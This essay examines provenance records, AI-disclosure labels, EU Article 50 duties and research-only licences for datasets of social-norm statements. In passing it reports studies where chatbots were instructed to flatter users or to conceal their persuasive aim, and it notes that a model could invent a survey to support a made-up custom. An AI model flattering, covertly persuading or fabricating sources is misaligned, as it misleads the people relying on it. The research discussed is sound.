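Researchers already have a standard way to document a whole dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. The datasheet covers why people created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it.

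A datasheet for Social Chemistry 101 would state that nearly all the people who wrote its rules were long-term residents of the United States. This would help a developer decide whether to train a chatbot for India on those rules. It would help much less in judging a single rule, because the writers may agree on some rules and be evenly split on others.

Records for single statements take more work, but a program can fill in many of the fields. NormSage already kept each norm's source dialogue, a confidence score and GPT-3's explanation. The number of raters and the amount of disagreement are harder to fill in, because someone has to ask people to rate the statement.

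### Choosing between a philosopher and GPT-4

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how people respond to advice when they know it came from an AI. They took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. Given one example of Appiah's style, GPT-4 wrote an answer to each dilemma. The researchers divided 642 people into three groups and gave each person five of the dilemmas.

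The first group saw no advice and chose a human expert over an AI such as ChatGPT for 72.6% of the dilemmas. The second group read both answers with their sources shown and chose Appiah's answer 53.2% of the time. The third group read the same answers with the sources hidden and chose Appiah's 46.3% of the time.

The large drop after the first group may be partly due to people losing their prejudice once they saw how good the AI's advice was, but the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the others said which answer was more useful to the letter writer. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this change may explain some of the drop.

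Only the comparison between the second and third groups isolates the label's effect, which was to move about 7% of choices from the AI to the human. Participants also rated advice from Appiah, a professional philosopher, 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale when they knew the sources, with no clear difference when they didn't. So a label can change how people compare two texts. But even with the label, participants preferred GPT-4's answer for nearly half the dilemmas. Norm statements also usually appear without an alternative to compare them with, and the experiment didn't measure whether either answer changed anyone's mind.

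### Labels and persuasion

Labels have had even less effect in experiments that measured changes of mind. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected the factual errors, then either attributed the message to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or named no author.

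The messages moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label is unlikely to have reduced persuasion by more than about 2 points. Messages with the AI label persuaded people 1.04 points less than those with the human label, but this could easily be chance. Among older people, the gap was about 3 points.

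*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same thing in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Attitudes moved 12.6 points toward the policy without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. The label may have failed because 98% to 99% of participants in every group realized they were talking to an AI. That can't explain why the label tested by Gallegos and colleagues also made no difference. Only 31% of their participants who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label was new information for most people. However, their label described the AI as an expert, and a less flattering one might have worked better.

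*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to everyday manners. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. This lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations, but it didn't detectably change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small effect on how right people felt, up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

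Krügel and colleagues also found that people trusted the same advice less when it was attributed to ChatGPT rather than a moral advisor, but were no less influenced by it. Labeling suggestions "from AI" likewise did little to discourage Schroeder and colleagues' annotators from adopting them.

Some studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. However, people can rate an argument as weak and still change their minds after reading it.

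The strongest contrary evidence is about images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share the post.

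The difference between pictures and text makes sense, because a photograph is evidence that something happened and loses that value once the viewer learns that no camera took it. A statement like "It is rude to interrupt" isn't evidence of an event, whoever writes it.

If a label did make readers doubt norm statements, they might doubt an accurate sentence about Jaipur as much as an invented one about Finland. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which AI labels made news headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false.

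### Disclosing more than the author

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also had a third group, whose label quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to hide its aim. Attitudes in this group moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as in the others. More informative disclosure can therefore reduce influence. But people who read this label had a good reason to resist, because they learned that a campaign was secretly trying to persuade them, and provenance records rarely contain anything that alarming.

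The record for NormSage's statement might still make readers more cautious, since few people would want to learn manners from a comedy. The survey record could have the opposite effect. People tend to follow what they think others do and approve of, so "68% of adults in Jaipur" might well be more influential than the norm stated alone, which would be reasonable for a visitor to Jaipur. The sensible aim is to make a statement's influence depend on its evidence rather than to reduce the influence of every statement.

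An experiment could test this by showing different readers the same statement with an agreement figure of 90%, 55% or 20%, and showing others the record that names the film. If the record works, readers' beliefs about Jaipur should follow the figures, and naming the film should change those beliefs very little. If readers shown 20% came to believe the statement as much as those shown 90%, they would evidently be ignoring the record.

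### How a record gets lost

The simplest way to lose a sentence's provenance record is to copy the sentence without it. For example, someone might paste NormSage's sentence into a slide for a training course and leave the other fields in the database.

Summarizing does more damage because it can mix good evidence with bad. A model condensing a page of customs might combine the Jaipur survey with the sentence from the film and write "Indian hosts insist". This drops the city and the percentage, and the reader can't tell that one of the two sources was a comedy film.

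Training removes the link between a statement and its provenance record, because a model's weights don't reliably store where each statement came from. Including the records in the training text wouldn't reliably fix this, because the model might reproduce "68% of adults in Jaipur" or write a different figure just as fluently. It is safer for a chatbot to look up the statement and its record in a database when a user asks, and to quote both.

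### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, covers the first kind of disclosure. The amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems left Article 50 almost unchanged. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that the only extension gave providers of generative systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output, and that deadline has now passed.

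The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the duties, three of which could affect norm statements:

- A company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- It must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect.
- An organization that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

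Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) don't require marking for very short outputs, such as single words and captions, or for messages that only machines read. Delphi's "it's rude" might therefore not need a mark, and NormAct's cues to a robot's planner certainly wouldn't need one. A chatbot's paragraph about Indian hosts would, but a tourist would have to run a detection tool to see the mark.

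A city's leaflet telling newcomers how to behave might count as text on a matter of public interest. The law firm Peterka & Partners points out that whether the labelling rule applies to such text depends on when it is published, so a sentence that NormSage generated in 2022 could need a label if the city published it today.

None of these duties requires disclosing whose norm a sentence reports. The European Commission says that marking concerns how a system created the content, and that providers don't have to keep a full provenance chain. It counts an AI-written summary as new content that needs a mark. If a model condensed the Jaipur survey into "Indian hosts insist", its provider would have to mark the sentence as machine-generated, but wouldn't have to disclose that 32% of respondents disagreed.

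The European Commission sets a fairly high standard for the human review exception. Reviewers need relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should also be public, so that readers can complain to someone. But once the city has met these conditions, it can print the bare sentence without disclosing that a machine wrote it, who checked it, or how. Reviewers who share a blind spot could approve a false norm, and the leaflet would look as though the city's own staff had written it from experience.

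### Auditing, correcting and disputing a norm

Provenance records would let an auditor list every statement about India that rests on the film *Outsourced*, or every one that no Indian has checked, without investigating each sentence from scratch. They would also make corrections quicker, because if researchers decided that the film was poor evidence, they could find everything that came from it in one search and then withdraw it.

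A record also gives people something specific to dispute. A woman in Jaipur who sees a norm with no record can reply only that her own family doesn't follow it. If she can see the survey behind it, she can object that it left out the surrounding villages, or that the Hindi question was leading, and the people who ran it would have to respond. This partly answers Talat and colleagues' complaint that nobody has to justify a generated verdict. But if she thinks the custom itself is bad, a better survey won't settle that, because it only measures what people expect.

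All of this depends on the record being true. A model can invent a survey to support a custom it made up, so auditors need access to the underlying data. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that correct source labels added little to what people could tell from the advice itself, while wrong labels made it harder to tell different kinds of advice apart. A false provenance record could similarly be worse than none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that disclosures depend on what the company chooses to report, and argue for making them binding and open to audit.

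Even an accurate record can't undo the effect a statement has already had on its readers. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot shifted participants' judgments, and the shift was still present two weeks later. If the researchers withdrew the sentence about Indian hosts tomorrow, someone who read it last month and now presses food on every guest would have no reason to look it up again.

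## Research-only release and use agreements

A data use agreement can bind a developer who downloads a collection of norm statements, but not a tourist who later reads one of them in an app. Ziems et al. and Fung et al. both say their work is for research purposes only and require people who use their data to complete such an agreement.

Ziems and colleagues want to prevent people from mistaking their rules of thumb for a universal ethical system. They say the judgments their models generate "should not be taken as moral advice", but as explanations of how some people might judge a chatbot's reply. Fung and colleagues are more concerned about malicious use. An agreement offers weak protection against either problem. The people most likely to mistake a rule for advice are readers who never downloaded the data, and someone with malicious plans can complete the form and ignore the agreement.

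### Whom the terms bind

A data use agreement is a contract, so it generally binds only the people who accept it. Suppose a student completes the agreement for the Moral Integrity Corpus and gives the file to a friend, who builds an etiquette app with it. The student may have breached the agreement, but neither the friend nor the app's users ever accepted it.

A copyright licence applies more widely, because copyright restricts everyone who copies a protected work. But it is poorly suited to norm statements, because United States copyright law doesn't protect short phrases or text that no human wrote. "It is rude to interrupt" is a short phrase, and GPT-3 wrote NormSage's statements. Copyright may give some protection to the selection and arrangement of a whole collection, but a company that copied fifty norms about India might well not infringe it.

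The corpus's terms also seem to conflict with each other. On the GitHub page for *The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC)*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues ask visitors to complete a "short Data Use Agreement" before following a link to the data. The same page puts "this work" under a Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its creators and share their adaptations on the same terms. The notice doesn't specify whether "this work" includes the data. If it does, the friend with the etiquette app could point to a licence that permits what the paper rules out.

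"Research purposes" is vague too. Several of the corpus's creators worked on it at Meta's AI research laboratory. If a company's researchers train a chatbot on the corpus and publish a paper about it, and their colleagues then release the chatbot, it is hard to say when the research ended.

The team that issued an agreement, or its employer, could sue over a breach. It would first have to discover the breach, prove it and decide that a lawsuit was worth the money. Neither team's ethics statement describes any check or penalty. A family in Jaipur whose customs an app misrepresents would normally have no claim, because it isn't a party to the agreement.

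Within research, publishers may be more practical enforcers than courts. *About Datasets*, Kellenberger's help page for paper authors, advises that papers generally shouldn't use datasets their creators have withdrawn, and that authors who do must explain why. But a publisher can't enforce this against a company that doesn't submit papers.

### Delphi's public demonstration

From October 2021, anyone could type a situation into the Allen Institute's web page and read Delphi's verdict on it. The page presented Delphi as a research prototype and warned against using its outputs as advice. By the July 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues had counted more than four million queries, or roughly 15,000 a day, far more than they had expected. Citing three 2021 press articles about Delphi, they described its performance on the public's questions as "surprisingly good, yet unsurprisingly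 biased".

Four million queries don't show that people treated Delphi as an authority, because the total includes people testing the system as well as people who wanted an answer. Someone who asks about "mass genocide for greater good", one of the queries the team later reported, is probably testing it, while someone who asks whether to skip a friend's wedding may want advice.

No experiment seems to have tested whether Delphi's disclaimer worked. Ibrahim and colleagues' results aren't encouraging, since their warning banner lowered trust in a chatbot without detectably reducing its influence. Delphi's page also gave people conflicting messages by warning them not to take its outputs as advice and then displaying verdicts such as "You shouldn't."

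Jiang and colleagues retrained Delphi using queries from the public, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other social identities, such as religion and nationality. The retrained model, Delphi+, replaced the original on the public page. The researchers also built an experimental version that combined Delphi's judgments with ten written moral principles. It did 3.7% better on morally charged queries from the demonstration and 2.0% worse on the standard test.

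Open access also let outsiders scrutinize Delphi, as in Fraser and colleagues' questionnaires and Rystrøm's comparison with opinion polls. Delphi began as a demonstration with a warning, but its team has since made the code, models and training data public, so other developers can now run it themselves.

### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

No one seems to have measured whether users of the two norm collections follow the agreements. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, in which Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied three datasets of photographs of people that researchers use to develop face and person recognition. They examined a sample of 946 papers that cited these datasets, or other datasets and models derived from them.

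The creators of two of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in April 2019 after critics objected to how they had collected the pictures and how others were using them. The researchers sampled about a fifth of the relevant papers and found that those published in 2020 still used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative of it 54 times, and DukeMTMC 73 times. If the sample was representative, the totals were around 270 and 365.

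The creators were partly responsible, because they never clearly told people to stop. Microsoft, which had released MS-Celeb-1M, told a reporter only that "the research challenge is over". Taking down the website also removed the official copy of the licence, so someone who found the pictures elsewhere could no longer look up the rule against redistributing them.

The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories offering models trained on the dataset, and 18 of them allowed commercial use. Some developers evidently thought that a dataset's terms don't apply to models trained on it. One wrote in an online discussion that nearly everyone assumes so, because the alternative "would be extremely inconvenient". A dataset's creators can avoid this ambiguity by stating what people may do with models trained on it. The Montreal Data License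 is a template that lets them do this. Peng and colleagues describe their evidence on commercial use as tentative and anecdotal, since companies rarely disclose what they trained on.

The third dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has the disclaimer that most closely parallels a "not moral advice" notice. Its creators added it in 2019, and it says that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that a system is suitable for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues point out that the disclaimer had no legal weight, and they found four commercial systems that advertised their scores on the dataset.

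Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy notes that neither DukeMTMC nor Labeled Faces in the Wild required users to give its creators any information. The norm collections' agreements might work better, because a team that collects completed agreements at least knows whom to contact about a correction or a withdrawal, though it still won't know who received a copy from someone else.

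### How terms disappear between datasets and applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licence terms from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models, into software on GitHub. They searched GitHub for programs that named any of 9,112 popular models and analyzed the code to confirm that each program loaded the model. They compared the licences at each step. The table shows how often the next product kept the same type of licence. "Permissive" licences allow almost any use if the user keeps the required notices.

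| Type of licence | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% |

If the two steps are independent, a non-commercial condition on a dataset would reach an application only about 1.4% of the time ($0.207\times0.067$). The share-alike row applies to the Moral Integrity Corpus, which has a Creative Commons share-alike licence.

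A hobbyist who leaves the data's non-commercial condition out of a program may still follow it by never earning money from the program. But the next developer, who might earn money from it, won't see the condition.

Developers often fail to meet even the easiest licence terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked at products with permissive licences, which require little more than passing on the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the 1,015 datasets and 95.8% of the 4,077 models. Where a dataset included both the text and the notice, only 27.6% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 5.8% of applications kept the corresponding notice from a model. If developers don't pass on text that is this easy to include, they are unlikely to pass on a warning that norm statements aren't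 moral advice.

Telling developers about licence conflicts helps only a little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, notified developers of 60 conflicts, and at the time of writing the developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight. They found at least one conflict in 52% of the chains linking applications, language models and datasets, but they count strictly, so this includes some combinations of permissive licences that programmers routinely use together.

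### Licences that restrict conduct

A behavioural-use licence lets anyone use a model or dataset, including commercially, but forbids particular uses. The best-known family is the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which restrict uses such as surveillance or generating misinformation. These licences commonly require developers to pass the restrictions on to their own users.

A behavioural-use licence suits norm statements better than a research-only condition, because the harm depends mainly on what people do with a statement. Such a licence for NormSage could allow a commercial travel guide but forbid scoring job applicants' manners, removing comments without an appeal, or presenting the statements as moral advice. It could also require anyone who republishes a statement to include its provenance record. A research-only condition would block the travel guide, and it might allow a university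 to score real applicants as an experiment.

The restrictions work only if they reach the people who might break them, which rarely happens. In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that only 0.4% of applications kept the type of licence that carries such restrictions, and calculated that 35.5% of all links between models and applications violated the model's terms.

The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on how the researchers counted. Under two other sets of compatibility rules, the rate was 1.1% and 3.2%. In 84.9% of the violations they found, an application under a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence. Without these cases, the rate would fall from 35.5% to about 5%. The researchers argue that the other rules miss the restrictions peculiar to AI licences, which is a fair criticism, at least of rules written for ordinary software. However, courts have settled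 few such questions, and the audit shows only that the terms disappeared from the licence files, not that anyone used a model for surveillance.

Carelessness seems a more likely cause than defiance. Jewitt and colleagues' software could find a licence that would have satisfied all the terms for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. Developers also find AI licences confusing. Wang and colleagues report that questions about what a licence means made up 21.1% of licensing discussions about language models, compared with 3.6% of those about ordinary software.

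### What restriction gains and costs

A form slows down casual reuse. Someone who wants a few hundred norms for a weekend project may look elsewhere, and someone who fills out the form learns that the data comes with warnings. Peng and colleagues observe that withdrawing a dataset can influence what the research community considers acceptable even if people can still get the data, provided that its creators explain the withdrawal clearly. An agreement also makes it easier to assign blame. If a company agreed to use NormSage's norms only for research and then sold them as etiquette lessons, it could hardly claim that it had misunderstood their purpose.

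These benefits depend on people being willing to comply. They are still worth having, since most misuse of norm statements would probably come from developers who hadn't thought about whose norms they were using and might change their plans if someone told them.

The main drawback of research-only release is that it reduces outside scrutiny. The people best placed to correct a statement about Indian hosts live in India, and few of them are researchers. A shopkeeper in Jaipur, a journalist or a campaigner who wanted to read the norms about the city might not count as doing research. Peng and colleagues raise a related problem with withdrawing data, citing Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen's argument that people need to be able to study the datasets behind systems that affect everyday life. If a team deleted a faulty collection of norms, nobody could check which of its errors had ended up in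 the chatbots trained on it.

To try to avoid this, Fung and colleagues plan to publish their software for public auditing while restricting the data. Auditors could then examine the method, but others could use it to generate new norms, which an agreement about the existing data wouldn't cover.

The teams also can't easily check compliance from outside. A company can reword a ten-word norm in seconds, and inspecting a trained model doesn't show which sentences it learned from. Often there is no public list of the training data either. In a 2026 audit of 152,246 models, Jewitt and colleagues could link only 39,942, about a quarter, to an identifiable dataset.

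A team could reduce this drawback by setting different rules for reading and bulk copying. Anyone could search the norms about their own country on a public page and report errors, while a developer who wanted all 20,500 in one file would have to complete the agreement. Someone could still copy the public page with a program, but the shopkeeper in Jaipur could see the collection's claims about her.

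### Chatbots under ordinary terms of service

When Ziems and colleagues released their corpus in 2022, a developer who wanted many norm statements had few other sources. Now anyone can ask a general chatbot for a hundred rules about Indian hospitality and get them within a minute. No research team's use agreement applies, because the user has taken nothing from the team's data.

The chatbot company's terms of service apply instead. These terms typically warn that answers may be wrong and forbid certain harmful uses, but they don't limit ordinary users to research, and they generally let people publish what the chatbot writes. Like a data use agreement, they bind the account holder, not the people who later read the text. It's also unclear how much attention developers pay to the terms. In a preliminary study of software that uses commercial models over the internet, Jewitt and colleagues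 found that 81.5% of the projects had permissive licences, but they left open how the developers reconcile those licences with the model companies' terms.

Research-only terms still matter for data that a chatbot doesn't supply, such as a large file of human-written rules with ratings and source conversations attached. But a careful developer who reads NormSage's terms and decides against commercial use can get similar sentences from a chatbot, without the source dialogue, confidence score or stored explanation. The agreement would then have had the somewhat perverse effect of steering the developer from traceable norms to untraceable ones.
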